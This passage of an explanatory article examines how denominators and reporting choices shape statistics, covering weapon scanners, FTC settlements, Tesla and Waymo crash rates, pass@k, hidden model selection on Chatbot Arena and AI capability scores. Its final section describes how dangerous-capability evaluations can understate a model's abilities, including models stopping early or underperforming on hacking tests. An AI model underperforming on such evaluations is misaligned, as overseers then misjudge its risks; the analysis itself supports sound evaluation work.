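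The 4.29% is a share of scans. A commentary published by Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, divided by the 130 alarms instead and reported a false positive rate of 90%. A passenger had about a 1 in 23 chance of a false alarm, while an officer who heard an alarm had about a 1 in 11 chance of finding a knife. At a station that scanned 10,000 passengers a day, a 4.29% rate would mean about 430 false alarms a day.

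Neither figure measures how many weapons the scanners missed, because the police didn't search everyone who passed without an alarm. The scanners found no guns in 2,749 scans, but there may have been none to find. Even if about one passenger in 900 had carried a gun, a perfect scanner would have had a 5% chance of finding none. Passengers could also refuse a scan, which anyone with a gun had good reason to do, and the police statement didn't include the number of refusals. The police could have measured the hit rate by sending plain-clothes officers through with guns.

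### What do the settlements establish?

In November 2024, the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, took action against Evolv, alleging that the company had made false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports the allegation that Evolv advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons. The agency alleged that they had missed a 7-inch knife used in a school stabbing, while setting off alarms for harmless items. Detecting all weapons means a hit rate of 100%, and supporting that claim would require a count of the weapons people carried through, including those the scanners missed.

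Evolv agreed to an order that bans unsupported claims about its products and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) shows that the agency and the company had both signed the order before the agency asked a judge to approve it. There was no trial to decide whether the FTC's allegations were true.

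A week later, the agency announced a case against IntelliVision, which sells face-recognition software. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices*, the agency alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for its claims that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates and was free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision also settled.

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the developers of the underlying model had trained it to classify only academic writing, and that in independent testing it was right just 53% of the time on general text. If half of those texts were written by AI, that is little better than chance. The allegation was mainly about which kinds of text the accuracy claim covered. Even for academic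 writing, nobody can work out the false positive rate from 98% accuracy alone. If it was 2%, a university that checked 5,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse 100 students. The agency made the order final in August 2025, and Workado now needs reliable evidence for any claim about its detector's accuracy.

The claims against Pieces and Evolv were allegations, although the Texas press release said that an investigation "found" that Pieces had made deceptive claims, and ConsumerAffairs wrote that the FTC "found" that Evolv's scanners had missed weapons. Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and told the HIPAA Journal that it believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. A company may settle because its claim was false or because a settlement without a fine is cheaper than a lawsuit.

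The law can also forbid a true claim. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, says the first count against Evolv concerns "false and unsubstantiated claims". A company that advertises 98% accuracy without having tested its product may therefore break the law even if a later test gives 98%. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, explain that Texas thinks it can act against a deceptive statement even if no consumer relied on it or was harmed, so a settlement there is weak evidence that anyone was misled.

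The settlements restrict what the companies may claim in future, but they don't establish how accurate the products were. To find out, a hospital that uses Pieces' summaries would have to define a severe error and then check a random sample itself. About 3,000 summaries without a severe error would be enough to support the company's original claim of 0.1%.

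## What should a self-driving car's crash rate be compared with?

A self-driving car's crash rate should be compared with the crash rate of whoever would have driven instead. The comparison depends on which crashes count (the numerator), which miles count (the denominator) and which drivers are in the comparison group. A poor match in any of these can make the car look safer than it is.

Suppose human drivers crash 0.2 times per million miles on highways and once per million miles in cities, and drive half their miles on highways and half in cities. Their overall rate is 0.6 crashes per million miles. A system that works only on highways, and drives as well there as people do, has a rate of 0.2. Its maker can truthfully say that it goes three times as far between crashes as the average driver, even though using it does not prevent any crashes.

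### Tesla's "nine times safer"

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot is mainly for highways, while Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets. Both need a driver who watches the road and takes over when necessary.

Until late 2025, Tesla published a quarterly crash rate for Autopilot. According to Hareyan, the rate for the third quarter of 2025 was one crash per 6.36 million miles, compared with a national average of one per 702,000 miles. Autopilot therefore went about nine times as far between crashes. But as Electrek (2025) pointed out, Autopilot's miles were mostly on highways, while the national average covers all roads, so this was largely the same comparison as in the example above.

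The two figures also covered different crashes. Tesla counted those in which an airbag or other active restraint went off, which it said meant nearly any crash at about 12 mph or more. It also made the fair point that police reports miss many minor crashes, by some estimates half. But the minor crashes that are reported to the police count against human drivers and not against Autopilot.

In November 2025 Tesla switched to reporting figures for FSD, separating major from minor collisions and highways from other roads. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* gives the new figure for roads other than highways. The highway figures below come from *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique by Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety. The 2026 figures come from *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家. "Newer Teslas" are those with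 active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| System | Miles per crash | Comparison group | Miles per crash | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, third quarter of 2025 | 6.36 million | US average | 702,000 | 9.1 |
| FSD on highways, November 2025 | 8.9 million | US average | 1.5 million | 5.9 |
| FSD on highways, November 2025 | 8.9 million | Newer Teslas driven by hand | 5 million | 1.8 |
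| FSD on other roads, November 2025 | 2.9 million | US average | 505,000 | 5.7 |
| FSD on all roads, July 2026 | 5.5 million | Newer Teslas driven by hand | 2.2 million | 2.5 |

On highways, the advantage falls from 5.9 to 1.8 when the comparison group is Tesla's own hand-driven cars, which Tesla calls the most direct and statistically valid comparison. But the larger ratios get the attention. In June 2026, Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reported on a claim of ten times. In November, Motorhead, a Tesla critic's newsletter, complained in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that the company was still promoting a ratio of nine.

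### How Tesla's new average works

To get its new US average, Tesla divides the miles driven by all vehicles in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Tesla chose these crashes because they seemed the closest match to its own major collisions. However, Koopman points out that a crash where a car needs a tow but no airbag goes off counts against the average driver but not against FSD.

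The government data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does. Tesla therefore split the national average between the two using the proportions of collisions among its own manually driven cars, so the "US average" for highways depends partly on Tesla's own data.

Some evidence suggests that the US average is a poor match. Tesla's oldest cars have no active safety features and are about as old as the average American vehicle. Off highways, they went 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with a US average of 505,000. FSD can't explain that gap. Tesla owners may drive more carefully or in safer places, or the two counts may include different crashes.

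Critics can also compare mismatched rates. Koopman notes that Tesla's average shows about three times as many collisions per mile off highways as on them, whereas federal statistics show 1.9 times as many deaths per mile on rural roads as on urban ones. He multiplies the two ratios to get a discrepancy of 5.7. But rural roads are often not highways in Tesla's sense, and a road where people drive fast can have few collisions but many deaths.

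### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla's best evidence is in its application for approval in Europe. The *Article 39* dashboard shows that 63% of FSD's North American miles in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% for newer Teslas driven by hand. If collisions are three times as common off the highways, this difference alone would let FSD go about 1.2 times as far between collisions as the hand-driven cars. Correcting for it would lower the latest ratio of distances between collisions from 2.5 to about 2.

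The dashboard avoids the problem by comparing collision rates on one type of road at a time.

| Fewer major collisions with FSD than with | Newer Teslas driven by hand | Teslas without active safety features |
|---|---|---|
| Main through roads | 69% | 90% |
| Busy town streets | 50% | 74% |
| Residential streets | 40% | 71% |

Dividing the rates in one column by those in the other implies that newer Teslas driven by hand had only a third to a half the major collision rate of the old ones. Comparing FSD with the average American vehicle, which is 12.6 years old, therefore credits FSD with the benefits of brakes and warning systems that work without it.

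Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla acknowledges that the dashboard's fleet-wide results don't control for weather, traffic or time of day. Suppose one mile in five on residential streets is five times as dangerous as the others, and drivers always handle those miles themselves. FSD would then have about 44% fewer collisions than the average hand-driven car even if it drove no better than people do. That would be enough to explain the 40% difference on residential streets, but explaining the 69% difference on main roads would take much stronger selection. Koopman concludes that Tesla's November report is of no use for judging safety. That seems too harsh given the later dashboard, but the dashboard doesn't show how much of the difference FSD caused.

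The comparison also depends on how crashes are classified after a driver takes over. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD makes a mistake and the driver takes over but crashes six seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving, which makes FSD look better and its comparison group look worse. A 30-second window would catch more of these cases, but it would also include some crashes that were entirely the driver's fault.

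Whatever window is used, the figures leave out crashes that drivers prevented by taking over in time, so they measure FSD and an attentive driver together. Tesla argues on its dashboard that this is the right way to judge a supervised system, and it is for someone deciding whether to use FSD as intended. But the figures can't show how safe the car would be without a driver.

The newest European figures are even less informative. According to IT之家, Tesla says FSD is 8.5 times as safe as manual driving on European highways, where it had covered 41.9 million kilometres without a major collision. Dividing by zero collisions gives no definite ratio, so the 8.5 must rest on some additional assumption. On other roads, FSD had six collisions and Tesla claims a ratio of 2.8. With so few collisions, chance alone makes any ratio from about 1.3 to 7.6 plausible.

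### How Waymo makes its comparison

Waymo's robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, so no driver can take over before a crash. They had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Its count includes crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people outside its cars.

In Tesla's style of reporting, Waymo's result would be 5.6 times as many miles per crash. Tesla's own figure is "nine times", but the two companies count different crashes and use different comparison groups, so these figures don't show that a supervised Tesla is safer than a Waymo.

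Waymo's human benchmark uses crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

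| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

Waymo's crash rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If Waymo had used Phoenix's drivers as the benchmark everywhere, its headline reduction in crashes would have been 66% instead of 82%. Comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same city is fairer, but it makes the result depend heavily on how well each city records human crashes.

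### Is the 82% too high?

One objection is that Waymo raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. It divides the recorded rate by 0.68, based on a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. But the result doesn't depend much on the adjustment. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle is also 82% lower than the human rate, which isn't adjusted in that comparison.

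Another objection is that Waymo developed the method and calculated the figures itself. Its papers have passed peer review, but an independent calculation is better evidence. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger did one in *Rise of the machines* (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. They read the companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

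The 68% reduction is based on only 64 Waymo crashes that the researchers judged reportable. If they had judged twice as many reportable, the reduction would have been about 37%. The comparison may also understate Waymo's advantage, because people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable.

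Average human driving is also a low standard, since it includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It has compared itself with drivers of newer cars, in a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the average car explains little of its advantage.

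Some harms don't appear in any crash rate. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data don't count untouched vehicles. It doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful result.

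### What can outsiders check?

Anyone can recalculate Waymo's 82% because the company publishes its miles by area, the human benchmark data and a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers. Researchers can use those numbers to look up a crash and dispute how Waymo classified it. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the most serious crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a wheel came off. Waymo (2025) also keeps a log of changes to its data and methods.

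Tesla's European dashboard provides miles by road type and downloadable data, a large improvement on the old quarterly figure. But outsiders can't inspect the crashes behind the rates, because Tesla redacts relevant parts of its reports to the federal regulator. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such report, on a Model Y that left a Missouri interstate. Koopman also knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data because the damage was so severe. If Tesla's count leaves out crashes like these, the published rate is too low, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

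Even the independent check of Waymo relied on the company's own crash reports and mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only robotaxi operator in the IIHS study that discloses its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues also counted police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, Zoox and others, but couldn't calculate crash rates for those companies without their driverless mileage.

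## How do reporting choices change AI capability scores?

Developers of language models have no natural denominator like the miles that self-driving companies can use to calculate crash rates. They choose the tasks, the number of attempts and the version of the model to test, and then decide which results to publish.

### One success or no failures

Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so a model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Suppose it solves a given task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

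pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. Five attempts are enough to pull the two figures far apart.

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 98% | almost 100% | 90% |

These formulas apply to a single task, not to a benchmark's average. Two models can both average 50% on one attempt but score very differently on five. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% on every one of these measures, however many attempts it gets. A model with an even chance on every task would average 97% on five attempts if one success is enough, but 3% if all five must succeed. A reader therefore can't work out either five-attempt score from the one-attempt average.

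Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, is a fair measure if something other than the model can easily recognise a correct answer. A programmer with good tests can run five attempts and keep the one that passes, and a mathematician can do the same with a proof checker. (Someone trying to get past a model's safeguards also needs only one success.) Without such a check, the user has five answers and doesn't know which to trust. A company that lets a model process invoices unsupervised cares about p^k, the chance that all k are right. At 98% per invoice, the model will get a batch of 20 entirely right only about two times in three.

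Even on easy tasks, the best current models' scores depend on how success is counted. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

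The weaker models show more clearly how much the choice of metric can hide. Among 12 representative models, one-success scores ranged from 98.5% to 100%, so all 12 looked about equally good, but their consistency scores ranged from 19% to 92%.

Errors also seem to cluster. Four variants with four tries each give a group of 16 answers. If a group counts only when all 16 are right, a model that has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would pass 61% of the groups. The top models passed many more, so they probably fail repeatedly on a few prompts and rarely on the rest. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

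Kelly and colleagues built each group from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Choosing hard cases, as OpenAI did for some of its mental-health tests, makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, so users should not expect the 86% to hold on ordinary easy questions.

### Why the best of ten scores too high

A developer can also get extra attempts by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. This raises the score even if all the versions are equally good.

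Suppose ten versions of a model have the same true ability, and their measured scores vary independently around it in a bell curve. Each score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true ability, so the chance that all ten are is 0.933^10, or about 50%. The best score is therefore as likely as not to be at least 1.5 standard deviations too high, and on average it is 1.54 too high.

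Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 100 questions, and each version has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. The standard deviation of each version's score is 4.6 percentage points, so the best of the ten will score about 77% on average. If the developer publishes the 77% without mentioning the other nine versions, readers will expect a better model than the one they get. Each additional version raises the expected best score by less. On average, the best score exceeds 70% by 0.56 standard deviations with two versions, about 2.0 with 27 and 2.25 with 50.

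### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over this kind of hidden selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, uses the votes to give each model a score that works like a chess rating. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, and a model 17 points ahead should win about 52%.

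Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names and made public only the one they preferred. They sampled 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Another 16 from Meta appeared on a separate leaderboard for images. The counts are approximate because models don't always identify their maker correctly. They also couldn't see the private models' scores, so outsiders don't know how much Meta gained.

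They estimated the gain with a simulation, but their paper gives two different results. In the summary of findings, testing ten variants adds about 100 points, but in the section describing the simulation, testing 20 adds about 50. These results can't both be right for the same set-up, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score. The gain depends on how much the variants' scores vary. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 requires about 27.

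Singh and colleagues also ran two small experiments on the real site with models from Cohere, an AI company that employs several of them and competes on the same leaderboard.

| Models entered | Higher score | Lower score | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, entered twice | 1069 | 1052 | 4 |
| Two versions of a larger model | 1097 | 1059 | 9 |

The gap in the first experiment is close to what chance would produce. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. The result still shows that chance alone can move a model several places up the leaderboard. The 38-point gap in the second experiment is harder to explain by chance, so one version was probably better at pleasing Arena voters.

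### How much of the gain was luck?

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread unrelated to the Arena. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. That is plausible if the tested models are equally good. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal models would be about 14 points too high. (Singh and colleagues get 18 for this case, but they use an approximation that overstates the gain.)

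Most of the disagreement arises because Singh and colleagues' larger figures include real differences between variants. Suppose the true Arena scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and voting adds an error with a standard deviation of 6. The top-scoring variant will score about 32 points above the average. About 3 of those points come from luck and will disappear with fresh votes. The other 29 will remain because Arena voters prefer that variant.

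LMArena regards those lasting gains as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is partly right, but a company that enters only one variant has to guess which of its candidates voters will like, and on average it will end up 29 points behind an equally good rival that tested ten. Voters may also prefer a variant for its style, and that gain won't carry over to other uses.

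LMArena says any provider may test as many models as its capacity allows, and that it published this policy in March 2024. It also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some companies knew they could test models privately.

In its first reply, LMArena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed by this reply because it doesn't address the complaint that companies can enter dozens of models and leave the worse scores unpublished. The rule prevents a company from advertising an unreleased model's score, but the company can still use the scores to choose which model to release.

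As a partial remedy, LMArena later promised to label the winner's score "provisional" until the public model has collected 2,000 new votes, but only if the company tests more than ten models in parallel. A company that tests exactly ten avoids the label. If the winner among ten equally good models had 2,000 votes when the company picked it, luck would have raised its score by about 12 points, and another 2,000 votes would halve that to 6.

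The two sides also categorised open models differently. LMArena said that Singh and colleagues put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. They count another 29.7% as "open-weight" models, such as Llama, which people can download but whose licences restrict their use. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Singh and colleagues also report that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They describe this as a relative gain of 112%, but it is a gain of 26 percentage points. LMArena objected that the test has only 500 fixed prompts and that an AI model judges the answers, so the result may not apply to human voters.

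A company can also use a different version of its model for each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" in this way. Each score may be accurate for the version tested, but a reader will assume that a single model can achieve all of them.

### How many hidden versions could a lead survive?

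Outsiders can't correct a score for hidden selection if they don't know how many versions the company tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) instead calculates how many hidden versions a company could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically significant.

How much a developer gains by reporting only its best-scoring version depends on how alike the versions are. Ten copies that give identical answers get the same score, so picking the best gains nothing. Versions of one model tend to fail the same questions, so the gain from picking the best falls between that for identical copies and that for independent models. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related versions raise the threshold for statistical significance by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent ones. Treating Meta's 27 models as independent would therefore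 overstate how much selection could have inflated its best score.

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by their average accuracy on six fixed benchmarks. One analysis compared each of 395 models with the next one down, which gave 394 claims that one model is better than another. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one version. Of the other three, the third-place model's lead would no longer be significant if its developer had tried three or more versions.

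For neighbouring ranks, ordinary noise is therefore a much bigger problem than hidden selection. With 395 models in one list, neighbours are bound to have close scores, but the gap between 1st and 100th place may still be real.

The way a leaderboard averages its benchmarks also changes the score. In one experiment, Yang and Chen used two benchmarks, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319. If a model gets 80% on MMLU and 50% on GSM8K, the average of the two scores is 65%, but the share of all questions it answers correctly is 77%. Averaging the two scores gives each GSM8K question more than ten times the weight of an MMLU question. It also makes the overall score noisier, because GSM8K contributed about 91% of the chance variation.

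### Twenty-three missing problems

Developers can also leave out tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. In 2025 OpenAI reported its results on only 477 of them, because it couldn't run the other 23 on its own systems.

*Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (2025) reported a score of 54.6% on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and added in a footnote that the score would be 52.1% if the 23 omitted problems counted as failures. Giving both figures is a good way to report an incomplete test. The omission mattered more a few months later, when OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the 477 problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on all 500. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been anywhere from 71.5%, if it failed all 23 omitted problems, to 76.1%, if it solved them all,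 so the published figures didn't settle which model was ahead. If the omitted problems were about as hard as the rest, leaving them out made little difference to the score.

Developers have since largely moved on from this benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The full 500 problems were therefore never an ideal denominator either. Since a correct solution can fail, very high scores may partly reflect lucky guesses about what the tests require.

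### 372 problems out of 4,000

Some announcements give the number of successes but not the number of problems attempted. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

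The measure that matters in mathematics is the number of problems solved. A proof is just as useful if the model failed on ten other problems, and one solution to an important open problem is enough to show that a model can do such work. Mathematicians don't publish lists of the problems they couldn't solve, so there is no human percentage to compare with the 9%.

Someone who wants to give the model their own problem needs to know the share of problems on which it made headway. If their problem resembles those in OpenAI's set and they prompt the model only once, it will probably fail. The share also helps with estimating costs, since OpenAI paid for about 11 attempts for each one that made headway. But the share depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose. Adding another 4,000 on which the model would make no headway would halve the share without making the model any worse.

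The count combines full solutions with partial progress, and a reader who remembers only the 722 will think that the model solved almost twice as many problems as it solved or made progress on. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Because this is a share of papers, we can't tell from it how many of the 372 problems have such a proof.

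### Ninety percent of the code, a quarter of the research

In autumn 2026, Anthropic published two figures for how much of its work its model Claude did, but they measured different things. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision.

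The 90% and 26% figures are compatible because they have different denominators and count different things. The 90% describes who writes the code, but research also includes deciding what to try, designing experiments and interpreting the results. An engineer who plans a change and reviews the result is leading the work even if Claude writes every line. The 26% is more relevant for judging how close AI research is to running without people, though it rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It was also changing fast, having risen from under 1% in February.

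Even for programming, the 90% doesn't show how much human work Claude has replaced, because Claude greatly increased the total amount of code. According to the filing, the daily code contributed per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures measure code in the same way, the remaining 10% is about four and a half times what each engineer contributed in 2024. Engineers could therefore be writing several times as much code by hand as before. They probably aren't, since Anthropic says they increasingly direct and review, but the percentage alone isn't enough to rule that out.

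### Do laboratories report flattering benchmarks?

Individual cases can't show how common inflated scores are. Branford and Kraft see warning signs in Llama 4 and in OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which OpenAI then announced a striking result. But they concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for a general pattern and didn't find a significant one. Their statistical method uses 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The study came from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, which funded it.

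If laboratories train for certain benchmarks, or publish results only where they do well, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one leading laboratory had published a result with ten on which none had. Models looked more capable on the first group by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the pace they estimate. The difference was not statistically significant. When they repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random, between 10% and 37% of the divisions, depending on the set-up, produced a difference at least as large.

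With only 19 benchmarks, the test could detect only a large effect. Judging from those percentages, the difference would have had to be roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant. A smaller effect could still matter a great deal for rankings, because the ten most capable models were all within about 0.2 units of each other. The best estimate is a small positive effect.

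The test is also designed to detect a boost that all laboratories share. The first group included every benchmark on which at least one of eight laboratories had published a score. If one company reports only the coding tests it does well on and another only the mathematics tests, both sets go into the same group, and the advantages may cancel out. Ho and colleagues found signs of such specialisation in Claude models, which did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A company with that profile could look better overall than it is by publishing only its coding results.

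Finally, many of the scores didn't come from the laboratories. Epoch AI ran five of the 38 benchmarks itself and collected the rest from outside sources. When it runs SWE-bench Verified itself, a developer's decision to leave out 23 problems doesn't affect the result. The study is therefore better evidence about training for particular benchmarks than about the reporting choices described here. A more direct test would compare each laboratory's published scores with independent runs of the same models on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts.

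## How do reporting choices change AI safety scores?

Developers want high scores on tests of programming or mathematics. A low score is better for them on tests of whether a model could help somebody break into a network or make a biological weapon, because a high score may oblige the company to add safeguards or restrict access. Allowing the model only one attempt, giving it poor tools or testing an early version can lower its score and make it look safer than it is.

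### When a low score is good news

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge, even if it has knowledge that a determined user could extract. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. Anthropic did this for several biology tests in its *System Card* (2026), the document that reports its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. The helpful-only version was an earlier snapshot, so it may have been weaker than the released model, though Anthropic considers it representative. It also occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

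Scores also depend on how attempts are counted. One of the card's hacking tests gives a model five tries at turning each of 50 groups of known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working attack. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of the 250 trials, or 52%. For an attacker who can also try five times, the more useful figure is the number of groups in which the model succeeded at least once. That could be anywhere from 27 to all 50, or 54% to 100%. Models also sometimes stop early, which can lower their scores. On another hacking test, Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.8 out of 16 stages when it could stop at any time, and 12.6 when the testing software told it to keep trying.

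Faulty tools can unintentionally lower a score. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on an exercise in which teams used the model for difficult biology. They ran into significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools, not necessarily to the model. A well-organised group could fix such problems, so the model might help such a group more than it helped these teams. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but wants to know what score would have crossed it.

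When a test does have a fixed threshold, that threshold can be very demanding. In one of the September tests, a model must design DNA for ten pathogens and succeed on all ten to reach even the "low concern" level. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one. A model that succeeded on nine would also fall short, although someone misusing it would need only one. The strict rule did little harm here, because Anthropic doubts that the test shows whether the designs would work and plans to drop it. Anthropic also concluded from its other tests that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed the lower of the company's two thresholds.

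Developers can also apply different standards of proof to high and low scores. Anthropic tests how well helpful-only models run a simulated political influence campaign. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32 in the two scenarios as evidence that the model was well below the capability needed to run such an operation by itself. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier. The company called this result inconclusive because the scores were close to the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons for doubt, but the targets were also simulated in July. Trusting only the low scores makes sense if simulated people are easier to manipulate than real ones, which nobody has established.

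Anthropic may skip labor-intensive tests, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, when it thinks a new model is no more capable than its predecessors. This saves effort, but it means Anthropic uses simpler tests to decide which models get the more thorough ones.

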